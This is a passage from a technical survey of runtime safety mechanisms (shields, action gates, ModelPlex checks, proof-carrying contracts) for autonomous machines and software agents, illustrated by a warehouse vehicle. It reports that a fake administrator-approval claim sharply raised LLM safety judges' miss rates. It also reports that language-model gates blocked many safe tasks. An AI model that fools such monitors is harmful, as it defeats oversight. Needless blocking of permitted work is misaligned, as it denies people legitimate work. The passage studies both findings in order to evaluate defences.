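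Their shield needs a correct map of which states can follow which, but not the probabilities of different outcomes. If a fallen pallet blocks the only aisle to the dock, no choice of actions will get the vehicle there. Anand and colleagues' shield can adapt to some changes during operation, including failed actuators, but only if a way to the goal remains.

### Gates before irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* develops a theory for software agents that send emails, move money or change files. A gate allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect, and nobody can undo the action afterwards. The gate must prevent every violation and leave every compliant run unchanged.

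Under these conditions, a gate can enforce a policy with at least one permitted run if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognize every acceptable beginning with its available memory and tests. If the policy is not a safety property, some infinite run violates it even though each of the run's finite beginnings could still continue in a compliant way. The gate must allow each action in that run, because blocking it would interfere with a compliant run that starts the same way, so the gate allows the entire violating run.

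For example, a policy might require every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives, but a gate must allow or block it immediately. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with any agent that would have confirmed. Replacing the payment with another action does not help either. A gate has the same problem when a vehicle tries to lift a pallet that it must eventually deliver.

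This result assumes that the gate's tests are always correct. A gate can add up payments exactly, but deciding whether an email contains private information requires judgement, often by a language model. The gate then misses some violations and blocks some harmless actions. For any given miss rate, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of false blocks, and combining rules that use the same information cannot lower it. Misses also accumulate, like the small risks that a probabilistic shield permits. If a gate misses each violation with an independent probability of 5%, the probability that at least one of 20 attempted violations gets through is about 64%.

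*What Can Be Enforced?* tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious. When its method for setting thresholds had to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, it set every judge's threshold so low that the gate would block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had this result, because the method used half the malicious examples at a time, and 17 or 18 examples are too few to support a 5% guarantee. With a 10% target, one judge missed 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones. Adding a short claim of administrator approval, as an attacker could, raised the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

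Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In 949 runs of an agent under attack, one gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. It blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 pairs of runs, the same gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with it. Testing an agent without a gate therefore cannot establish how safe it will be with one.

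### Arbitrary programs and small specifications

Hamlen and colleagues' result about undecidable properties applies to arbitrary programs. A loader that reads a manifest has an easier task, because its designers can choose a manifest language in which every check always finishes.

Temporal rules are harder, but many remain decidable. Basin and colleagues examined how difficult it is to determine whether a monitor can enforce a given rule:

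- For finite automata and LTL, the question is decidable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the rule, though it may take exponential time.
- For a version of LTL with time limits, the memory may grow exponentially. One reason is that their method translates each clock tick into a separate step, so a limit of 6,000 ticks takes four digits to write but thousands of steps to check.
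- For automata with an unlimited stack, no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

A stack can express the rule that a robot must retrace all its steps in reverse order after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent every event, including failures. It cannot enforce the rule if it can only observe failures, because a second failure may occur while the robot is still retracing its steps.

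*What Can Be Enforced?* finds a similar boundary for rules that use counters. It examines whether a set of rules can ever block anything, a basic check for mistakes. The question is undecidable if the language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and compare with zero, since two such counters can simulate any computer program. It is decidable if counters only go up and rules compare each counter with a fixed number. Such a language can express spending caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission". On the vehicle, it would cover "no more than 200 trips before a brake inspection".

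A restricted language makes the specification decidable, but not the behaviour of the control program that is supposed to obey it.

### Six constraints on the warehouse vehicle

In the following table, the loader checks the manifest but does not analyse the control program. The monitor can refuse commands and order a stop, but it has no plant model. The backup controller can only brake in a straight line.

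| Constraint | Loader | Monitor | Shield | Backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed cap:** never faster than 2 m/s | Partly: it can reject a higher declared limit, but cannot restrain a faulty controller | Mostly: it can refuse faster commands, but a ramp may still speed the vehicle up | Yes, if the model includes ramps and anything else that adds speed | Yes, if it starts braking before the vehicle reaches 2 m/s |
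| **Protective distance:** always enough room to stop before a rack | Partly: it can compare the declared distance with the stopping distance | Not reliably: the current distance may be sufficient when the next command makes it too short | Yes, within the model: it rules out commands that lead out of the safe set | Yes, if it takes over while the vehicle can still stop |
| **History rule:** no drive command after a door opens until a reset | Partly: it can check that the rule is consistent, but the door opens later | Yes: it can store one bit and refuse drive commands | Yes, if each state in the model includes that bit | Partly: it can stop the vehicle, but something else must remember the door |
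| **Response deadline:** at rest within 1.1 s of detecting a person | Partly: it can calculate the stopping time from the declared speed, delay and braking | Only by ordering a stop immediately, because refusing commands does not stop the clock | Yes, within the model: it can limit the speed in advance so that the vehicle can stop in time | Yes, if switching and braking together take no more than 1.1 s |
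| **Eventual delivery:** the pallet reaches the dock at some point | Partly: it can check a map for a route, but cannot keep the route clear | No: no finite run proves a violation, and refusing commands does not move the pallet | Only if it also enforces progress and the model contains a route that stays open | No: braking keeps the pallet where it is |
| **No leak:** messages reveal nothing about camera images | Only by a stricter rule: it can reject any configuration that connects the camera to the transmitter | Only by a stricter rule: it can block all messages after the camera has been on | No, if it models only motion, because the model contains no messages | No: it controls the brakes, and braking cannot recall a message |

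## What must be proved and what must be trusted

A shield keeps the warehouse vehicle away from a rack only if the plant model describes the brakes correctly and the shield's program contains no serious mistake. Engineers can prove some of these conditions but have to trust others, and the word "verified" does not show which ones they proved. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have engineers name the property they proved and list everything the proof assumes.

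### Four meanings of "verified"

For the warehouse vehicle, the word could refer to any of these claims:

- **The specification is consistent.** At least one trace satisfies all the rules, as a solver can prove.
- **The checker implements the specification.** The loader, monitor or shield lets nothing through that the rules forbid. Engineers can prove this about a program, as Cai and colleagues did for the proof checker Keel.
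- **The model implies safety.** With the mechanism in place, no run that the plant model allows violates the constraint. This is also a mathematical statement that engineers can prove.
- **The machine matches the model.** The real brakes achieve 2 m/s², the scanner detects whatever is in the way, and so on. Mathematics cannot establish facts about physical brakes, so engineers have to measure them.

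Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues strayed too far from its path because the proof covered a model without wheel slip or motor delays. The eBPF proof checker that Keel replaced contained mistakes. Even when all four claims are true, the specification may still omit something important, such as a vehicle rolling down a ramp with its motor off.

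### The trusted base of each mechanism

The trusted base consists of everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For each mechanism on its own, it looks like this:

| Mechanism | What engineers can prove in advance | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | The manifest meets the rules, and the loader checks them correctly | The declared braking figure, the list of connected parts, the signing key, and the control software that has to obey the accepted limits |
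| Monitor | It refuses every command that its automaton forbids | The wiring that sends every command through it, the sensors that report events such as an open door, the clock, and the motor drive's response to a stop |
| Shield | Every action it permits keeps the modelled vehicle in the safe set | The plant model, the conversion of sensor readings into the model's states, the wiring, and the computer's ability to answer in time |
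| Backup controller | It can keep the modelled vehicle safe from every state in its safe set | The plant model, the sensors, the decision module and its timing, the switch, and the brakes |

All four also depend on the specification, the compilers that translate their programs, and the processors that run them. A shield's trusted base includes the program that computed it, unless a smaller program checks the finished table of permitted actions.

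Engineers have to trust the control software only if they rely on the loader for safety. The run-time mechanisms are supposed to work whatever command that software sends, which is their main advantage, but they depend on more components working while the vehicle is moving.

A component's size is a poor guide to how much depends on it. The braking figure is a single line in the manifest, but the loader, the shield and the backup controller may all use it in their calculations. If the floor allows braking at only 1 m/s², all three can fail together, so they are not three independent layers of protection.

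### ModelPlex

Engineers cannot prove that a machine will always match its model, but they can check whether it has matched the model so far. ModelPlex, a method Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives this check from the safety proof, so engineers don't have to write it by hand.

**Write a hybrid model.** A hybrid model combines a controller's separate decisions with continuous motion. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The safety claim has this form:

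Init → [(Ctrl ; Plant)*] Safe

If the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, then Safe holds however often the controller decides (Ctrl) and the train moves (Plant). The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's controller makes a decision at least every 0.1 s and the brakes act immediately. The vehicle is safe when d ≥ 0, where d is its distance to a stationary rack. The controller may always brake at 2 m/s², but it may hold the vehicle's speed v only if d ≥ 0.1·v + v²/4. The model often permits both choices, so the proof covers any controller that stays within these limits, including a neural network.

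**Prove it safe.** The proof needs an invariant, and d ≥ v²/4 works. It implies d ≥ 0, and both choices preserve it:

- Braking for t seconds shortens the distance to the rack by v·t − t². It shortens the distance the vehicle needs for braking, v²/4, by exactly the same amount.
- Holding the speed for up to 0.1 s uses at most 0.1·v of the distance, which leaves at least v²/4.

If the invariant holds at the start, it holds after every cycle. Engineers can prove this in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for hybrid models.

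**Derive a formula for successive measurements.** Let d and v be one pair of readings, and d⁺ and v⁺ the next pair, taken t seconds later. ModelPlex asks whether the model has any run that leads from one pair to the other. After solving the equations of motion, only arithmetic remains. While the vehicle is moving, t must be at most 0.1 s, and one of these lines must be true:

- braking: v⁺ = v − 2t and d⁺ = d − v·t + t²
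- holding speed: d ≥ 0.1·v + v²/4, v⁺ = v and d⁺ = d − v·t

Testing the formula at run time takes a few operations per cycle. Real readings never match the model exactly, so engineers have to build tolerances into it, such as braking between 2.0 and 2.6 m/s² and a maximum sensor error, and then prove the wider model safe.

**Fall back if the test fails.** The vehicle then brakes fully, for example, and control passes to a backup.

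A shorter version of the formula can check a command before it reaches the motor. The command must be either to brake or to hold speed with enough distance ahead. Feng and colleagues describe using this check as a shield for a controller that learns to drive a train quickly, efficiently and comfortably.

### What a failed test reveals

Suppose the vehicle is 1.5 m from the rack at 2 m/s and brakes for 0.1 s. With small tolerances, the test could give these results:

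| Next reading | Result | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s, 1.31 m | pass | |
| 1.9 m/s, 1.31 m | fail: too fast | wet floor, worn brakes or a faulty wheel sensor |
| 1.8 m/s, 1.21 m | fail: too close | a person walking towards the vehicle at 1 m/s, or a scanner error |

If the measurements contradict the model, the model no longer describes what is happening, but the contradiction does not show why. This is more serious than a refused command because the proof no longer covers the fallback, which is braking. When the controller's command to hold speed too close to the rack is refused, the machine still matches the model, and the proof guarantees that braking will work.

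In the second row, the floor may allow braking at only 1 m/s². The vehicle then needs 1.8 m to stop from 1.9 m/s and has 1.31 m, so it hits the rack at about 1 m/s even though the test failed at the earliest opportunity. If the same reading had come during a routine slowdown 5 m from the rack, the vehicle could have stopped with about 3 m to spare. Engineers could therefore have the vehicle test its brakes briefly while there is plenty of room, but a passed test would not rule out a puddle further on.

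A failed run-time check should also have consequences after the vehicle has stopped. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each check to the claim that depends on it in the machine's safety case, the structured argument that the machine is safe enough to use. If a check failed, the software would mark that claim as reopened, and engineers would look for new evidence, such as another proof, a simulation or a manual review. The paper implements only the design-time part of this scheme, for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store.

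### Proofs that leave the brakes unknown

If engineers do not know how well the brakes will work, they can assume the worst, but the vehicle will then drive very cautiously. Feng and colleagues instead prove safety once for a family of models, and the machine determines during operation which models apply.

In their train example, the driver or controller requests an acceleration u, and the train's actual acceleration is

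a = θ·u + φ

The constants θ and φ are unknown, so the shield works with bounds on them. When the controller requests its strongest braking, B, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least θ_min·B − φ_max.

Suppose the same equation applies to the warehouse vehicle, with B = 2 m/s². If its engineers know only that θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.2 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.0 m/s², so stopping from 2 m/s may take up to 2 m. If measurements later narrow the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 1.75 m/s² and the maximum stopping distance falls to about 1.14 m. The shield can then let the vehicle drive closer to a rack before it slows down.

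Before operation, engineers prove that the controller is safe for all values of θ and φ within the bounds. They also prove that any state the shield classifies as safe remains safe when the bounds tighten, and that each rule for updating the bounds is sound. During operation, the software only does arithmetic and statistics. For example, if a request of 0 produces an acceleration of −0.1 m/s² and a request of −2 produces −1.9, then θ is about 1.8/2 = 0.9. Measurements are noisy, so the software combines many of them.

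The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. Feng and colleagues assume that the noise follows a normal distribution, in which large errors are rare but possible, so a bound may occasionally be wrong. Engineers choose the total risk of wrong bounds that they will accept. The agent can learn how to allocate this "safety budget", for instance by using more of it on a tighter estimate when the extra freedom is useful.

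Feng and colleagues demonstrated the method in four case studies, where the shields kept the agents safe and handled forms of uncertainty that earlier methods could not. The case studies mainly show how flexible the method is, since the evidence for safety comes from the proofs.

Those proofs still depend on assumptions about the world. In the example above, θ and φ never change, so the bounds can only get tighter. A vehicle that learned them on a dry floor would have the wrong bounds on a wet one. Another version handles a track whose slope varies by at most a known amount per metre, so its bound on the slope's effect loosens as the train moves away from the last measurement. This would suit a warehouse with gentle ramps, but friction can change within a few centimetres at the edge of a puddle. To allow for that, engineers would have to assume that friction varies so rapidly that earlier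 measurements would be of little use.

### Safe-ROS

Verifying a component can be much easier than verifying the machine that contains it. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a formally verified supervisor to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary, unverified ROS software handles navigation. The supervisor's only rule is that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

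One tool translated this rule from structured English into temporal logic, and a model checker explored every possible execution of the supervisor's program to confirm that the program follows the rule. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, to verify how the supervisor connects to the rest of the robot. They then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

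Benjumea and colleagues state that their framework focuses on enforcing rules such as safe distances, and does not verify sensor processing, ROS's message system or the safety of the whole robot. The proof therefore covers the supervisor's response to data showing that an obstacle is too close, but not cases where the laser scanner misses the obstacle or a message never arrives.

It also does not show that 5 cm is enough. With its delay of 0.1 s, the warehouse vehicle could stop within that distance only if it were moving at about 0.3 m/s or less. At 2 m/s it would travel 20 cm before the brakes took hold, so it would hit the obstacle at full speed even though it had obeyed the rule. The distance may be enough for a slow inspection robot, depending on its speed and brakes, which the rule does not mention.

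### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea of proof-carrying code to single actions by software agents. An agent might book a trip for a family under a contract that requires it to spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. The agent can act only through a set of tools, and it must attach to each tool call a proof that the action keeps to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

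The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove. Let C be the contract's constraints and D the model of the tool, where D(i, s, s′) means that using the tool with input i in state s may lead to state s′. For every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can observe, the agent must prove:

- there is at least one s′ with D(i, s, s′)
- for every s′ with D(i, s, s′), C holds in s′

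The second condition covers every state the tool might pass through, as well as the final one. Without the first condition, an agent could use a tool in a situation its model does not cover, because a statement about all possible outcomes is vacuously true if the model lists none.

In the paper's example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's company a commission. Nobody has rated the hotel, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking. It later accepts a €900 booking at a hotel rated 8. When someone requests the passport in a fraudulent email, the Airlock blocks the transfer because the recipient is not on the approved list, so it does not have to recognize the fraud.

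Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every moment, whatever the agent requests. Their theorem has four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The models of the tools include everything the tools can really do, along with relevant changes from outside.
- The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and the Airlock's own control routine keeps it there between the agent's actions.
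- The Airlock runs as specified.

None of these assumptions is about the agent, which may be incompetent or hostile. The assumption about the tools is harder to justify than the others, because a booking service belongs to another company. Suppose the agent has spent €1,900 and proves that a €100 booking stays within the budget. If the service then charges a €20 fee that the model omits, the family has spent €2,020 even though the proof is valid. The hotel rating is also only as reliable as its source. The contract names an "expert", such as an AI model with a fixed prompt, and treats its verdict as true.

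### Proving a policy or proving each action

With a conventional policy, engineers write rules for which actions may run, then have to show that no permitted action can cause harm. Ciliberto and colleagues use a self-driving car to explain why this is difficult. A crash is easy to define, but identifying every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to one is much harder. If the agent instead proves separately that each action is safe, it only has to deal with situations that occur, and it can change its plan as it goes. Engineers then don't have to write simple rules that might also forbid harmless actions.

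For a moving vehicle, however, engineers still need the general analysis even if the vehicle proves each action. If the contract requires only "no contact with a rack", a vehicle could prove that its next action causes no contact, even though the action leaves it too close to stop. The theorem excludes this case because it requires a control routine that can preserve the contract from every state the contract permits. The engineers would have to replace "no contact" with the safe set, which they can find only by working out in advance when the vehicle can still stop. A travel budget is easier, since waiting usually uses none of it.

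Time is another difference. Ciliberto and colleagues expect an agent to need seconds to prepare a request, and they allow for changes in the meantime by requiring the proof to cover a set number of control steps. The warehouse vehicle can travel 2 m in one second. An agent could prove that a planned route avoids a closed aisle, but the motor commands need a policy that engineers proved safe beforehand, such as the one in the ModelPlex example.

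### Bugs in verified systems

Formally verified software can still have bugs when the assumptions behind its proofs are false. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, found 16 such bugs in three systems through testing and code review. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most of the false assumptions concerned the interface between verified and unverified code. The researchers then built a testing tool for this interface, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

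Even a single proof took a lot of labor at the time. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to reduce this labor because language models are well suited to writing proofs. If a model makes something up, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, a scale that would have been impractical before. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody could read that much, so confidence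 in the proofs depends on the proof checker. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 existing tests, which feed a library unusual inputs to make it crash, into proofs that cover all inputs under 64 MB. The proofs establish that the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that meets this standard can still return a wrong answer. On the warehouse vehicle, software with such a proof could still calculate a stopping distance of 0.3 m instead of 1.2 m.

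Because the proofs concern compiled code, a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them. But they still rely on models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles considers a large trusted base, so the kind of weakness Fonseca and colleagues found is still possible. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs take less effort, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions. AI could make it much easier to prove that the vehicle's loader and shield contain no programming errors, but someone would still have to measure the vehicle's braking performance.

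### The EU rule for safety functions that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will apply from 20 January 2027 to machinery sold or put into service in the EU. It has special rules for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. If the warehouse vehicle had a system that triggered the brakes and kept learning to recognize people, these rules would apply to that system. They would not apply to a route planner that kept learning if a separate, fixed monitor handled all collision prevention.

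The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, explains that a third party must assess such safety functions. The manufacturer's own risk assessment must also include hazards that might arise later as the machine's behaviour evolves, if they are foreseeable when it goes on sale.

The regulation also sets requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy:

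- They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- They must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and manufacturers must keep these data for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

For control systems in general, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The warehouse vehicle would break this rule if it learned on empty mornings to shorten its protective distance to 0.8 m at full speed.

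These requirements describe results and leave the method to the manufacturer. A shield with a parametric safety proof could help show that learning never takes the vehicle beyond its limits, but the proof would not replace third-party assessment where that is compulsory. Neither Article 3 of the regulation nor Annex III defines "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the rules cover, for example, a neural network that stops learning before the machine is sold.

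## Hazards that remain uncovered

Suppose someone mops part of the warehouse floor, so the vehicle can brake at only 1 m/s² there. At full speed it needs 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 m to stop, instead of 1.2 m.

The loader still accepts a protective distance of 1.2 m because the manifest still lists the braking deceleration as 2 m/s², which is more than the vehicle can now achieve. A shield computed with that figure lets the vehicle hold full speed until it is 1.2 m from a rack. The vehicle then brakes but hits the rack at about 1.4 m/s, although the loader and the shield both worked as designed.

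The barrier filter uses the same figure, so it fails in the same way if an obstacle such as a fallen box first comes into view 1.2 m ahead. If the scanner detects a rack from far away, the result depends on the constant α. With α = 4, the vehicle brakes so late that it hits the rack at more than 1 m/s. With α = 1, the filter brakes early and gently enough for the vehicle to stay clear of the rack even on the wet floor, but no proof covers that margin.

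### When a measurement exposes the wet floor

A check that compares measurements with the plant model, as ModelPlex does, can use the wheel sensors to detect the weak braking within 0.1 s after the brakes take hold. However, wheels can lock on a wet floor, and the sensors then read zero speed while the vehicle is still sliding.

The laser scanner does not have this weakness, but it needs more time. After t seconds of braking, the vehicle is t²/2 metres closer to the rack than the model predicts. If the scanner's error can be up to 5 cm, the difference exceeds the error only after about 0.3 s.

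Both measurements come too late if the vehicle first brakes 1.2 m from the rack, because it is already braking as hard as it can when the warning arrives. The measurements help only if the vehicle has already braked on the same wet patch with at least 2.2 m to spare. It can then lower its top speed to 1.4 m/s, which lets it stop within 1.12 m on the wet floor.

### Late observations

A shield with the right braking figure can still act on old information. If a scanner reading arrives 0.2 s late, the vehicle has moved up to 0.4 m since the measurement. The shield can correct for this movement using its record of the vehicle's commands, but it has no such record for a person, who may have walked 30 cm in any direction in that time.

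In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields that allow for delayed observations. They assume engineers know the longest possible delay. The shield stores the actions taken since the last state it observed, and permits a new action only if the system can stay safe whatever the surroundings did in the meantime. To save time, the program that computes the shield increases the delay one step at a time. If no shield can keep the system safe from a given state with a delay of one step, none can with a delay of two, so the program discards that state before trying the longer delay.

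The researchers tested these shields in a driving simulator, with delays of up to three half-second steps. In one test, a car approached an intersection at the same time as another car, and in a second test, a car approached pedestrians. The shields prevented every collision. However, because the model rounds positions and speeds, the car in the pedestrian test sometimes entered states where the shield had no safe action left and could guarantee nothing. The car may have stayed safe in those states because the researchers had deliberately made the model's brakes weaker than the real ones.

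Longer delays also made the shields more restrictive. In a grid world, a robot collected treasure while a child chased it. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions rose from about 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps.

The longest possible delay may change after engineers have computed the shield. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents a hazard analysis from Amazon Robotics for a robot that, like the warehouse vehicle, drives at up to 2 m/s. In one scenario, a warehouse designed for 20 robots has 50, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no component has failed. If the warehouse vehicle's reaction delay rose to 180 milliseconds, it would need 1.36 m to stop on a dry floor. Engineers can guard against this by having the shield check the age of each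 reading and order a stop if any reading is too old.

### Mistaken observations

Perception software can also misreport what is there. A cautious shield permits only actions that are safe in every state that fits the observations. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) needs a list of all possible transitions, but not their probabilities. But such a shield gives a state with a probability of 0.01% as much weight as one with a probability of 49%.

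*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that covers some perception errors. The perception software outputs a set of states that contains the true state with a probability the engineers choose, and the shield permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. That probability holds only if the images during operation resemble those the engineers used for calibration.

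Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, keep track of probabilities and allow for errors in them. Their worked example can be applied to the warehouse vehicle. Suppose the shield puts the probability that an aisle is clear at between 40% and 60%. The camera software then reports "clear". Tests have shown that it does so in 70% to 90% of cases when the aisle is clear, and in 20% to 40% when it is not. The lowest probability consistent with these figures is

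(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

and the highest is about 87%. If the shield requires at least 60% before the vehicle may enter, it blocks the command. A shield that used only the middle of each range would calculate about 73% and allow it.

The method assumes an exact model of the machine's motion, and its guarantee weakens with every step. If each action is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The actual probability can be much higher.

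Scarbro and Mangal tested the new shield on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway. With a shield that relied on a single probability estimate, the aircraft strayed too far in 35.5% of runs. With the new shield, it did so in 25.5%, still a high failure rate for runs of only 20 steps.

### Obstacles that a neural network misses

Another option is to look for obstacles with two different programs. In Perception Simplex, which *Synergistic Simplex* builds on, a self-driving car has a neural network and a conventional program that searches the laser-scanner data. Engineers can calculate the minimum height at which the conventional program is certain to detect an obstacle. At distance x, this height is kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. From this they derive a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses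 a critical obstacle, the conventional program brakes the car to a halt.

The conventional program does not distinguish between lanes, so it may also stop the car for a harmless obstacle next to its path. *Synergistic Simplex* gives it the lane boundaries that the neural network has detected. The program then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in the next one. In the tests, the researchers made the network miss a stationary obstacle:

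| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The guarantee applies only if the sensors and brakes work, obstacles stand still and the lane boundaries are correct. If the network placed a boundary wrongly, the car might release the throttle but not brake for an obstacle straight ahead. *Synergistic Simplex* excludes this case from the guarantee because a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway. This exclusion is reasonable, but the change still increases the risk of a collision when obstacle detection and lane detection fail together.

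### Movements the model leaves out

On a dry floor, the vehicle travels 1.2 m in the 1.1 s it takes to stop. If a person walks towards it at 1 m/s during that time, they cover another 1.1 m, so the vehicle must start braking at least 2.3 m away to avoid hitting them. On the wet floor, it takes 2.1 s to stop, and the distance rises to 2.2 + 2.1 = 4.3 m. Correcting the assumptions that the floor is dry and that people stand still more than triples the distance given in the manifest.

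Engineers can add walking people and weak brakes to the plant model and recompute the shield. The new shield accounts for every transition in the updated model, but it offers no protection against hazards the model still omits, such as pallets falling from a shelf.

### Protections that are switched off

A check protects the vehicle only if every relevant command passes through it, and engineers or operators can turn it off. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

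According to Smart Cities Dive's report on the investigation, Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her, so it failed to predict her path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The car also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. These worked when a person drove the car, but Uber's design disabled them whenever the computer was in control. Uber had also disabled emergency braking in its own system, as Fortune (2018) reports. This left the operator in the driver's seat to prevent a crash, and a video described by the NTSB shows the operator glancing down several times beforehand.

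In another of Negri's scenarios, radio interference prevents an emergency stop command from reaching the robot. The robot does not acknowledge commands, so the loss goes unnoticed, and the robot's timeout does not trigger either. The proposed remedy is to require an acknowledgment within 10 milliseconds and resend the command up to three times if none arrives.

### Hazards nobody specified

Uber's system also had a design gap. According to Smart Cities Dive, it did not treat Herzberg as a pedestrian who might cross, because she was not at a crosswalk. A rule about pedestrians at crosswalks would not have protected her, even if the system had enforced it perfectly.

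Engineers can search for such gaps systematically with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method Negri uses. For each command a controller can give, they consider whether harm could result if the command is given, is missing, comes at the wrong time or lasts too long. For example, the robot might start moving again when its perception software's confidence recovers, even though a person is still 0.8 m away. A robot's inability to move also counts as a hazard in this analysis, so a rule that always stops the robot is not automatically safe. Amazon Robotics had not yet tested the resulting design in a warehouse when Negri presented it in March 2026.

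Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, automate part of this search for household robots. Their system, SafeGate, checks each instruction before the robot plans how to carry it out:

1. A language model lists possible hazards and missing information. It considers the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. For each, it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for harmful consequences after the task ends.
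2. The system matches each hazard with a template from a library written by people. A template contains conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before a certain action, and conditions that trigger a stop. For hot drinks, it might require a closed lid before the robot moves.
3. A fixed set of rules then decides. The gate rejects the instruction if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. If critical information is missing, it asks the user.
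4. If a hazard has no template, the system marks it as "unbound" and does not authorise the task until someone has written one.

The last rule prevents the robot from ignoring a hazard just because the library does not cover it. But the rule applies only to hazards that the language model has listed, so the gate cannot mark a hazard as unbound if the model overlooks it.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two language models, which judged the instructions directly, and with two systems that check plans against formal rules:

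| System | Unsafe tasks authorised, out of 100 | Safe tasks blocked, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

RoboGuard had blocked no harmless tasks in its own developers' tests, so these rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. SafeGate's developers wrote both the templates and the benchmark, which may favour their system. A system with a true error rate above 3% could also make no errors in 100 tasks.

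SafeGate did less well on ambiguous instructions, such as one to bring someone a bottle with unknown contents. It asked for more information, which was the right response, in only 28% of these cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. In a separate simulation of 30 hazardous tasks, SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard authorised 28. The simulation included no safe tasks, so a gate that blocked everything would also have had a perfect score.

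A mechanism that checks only for safety will also allow a command that breaks no safety rule but that nobody had the authority to give.

### When a second layer helps

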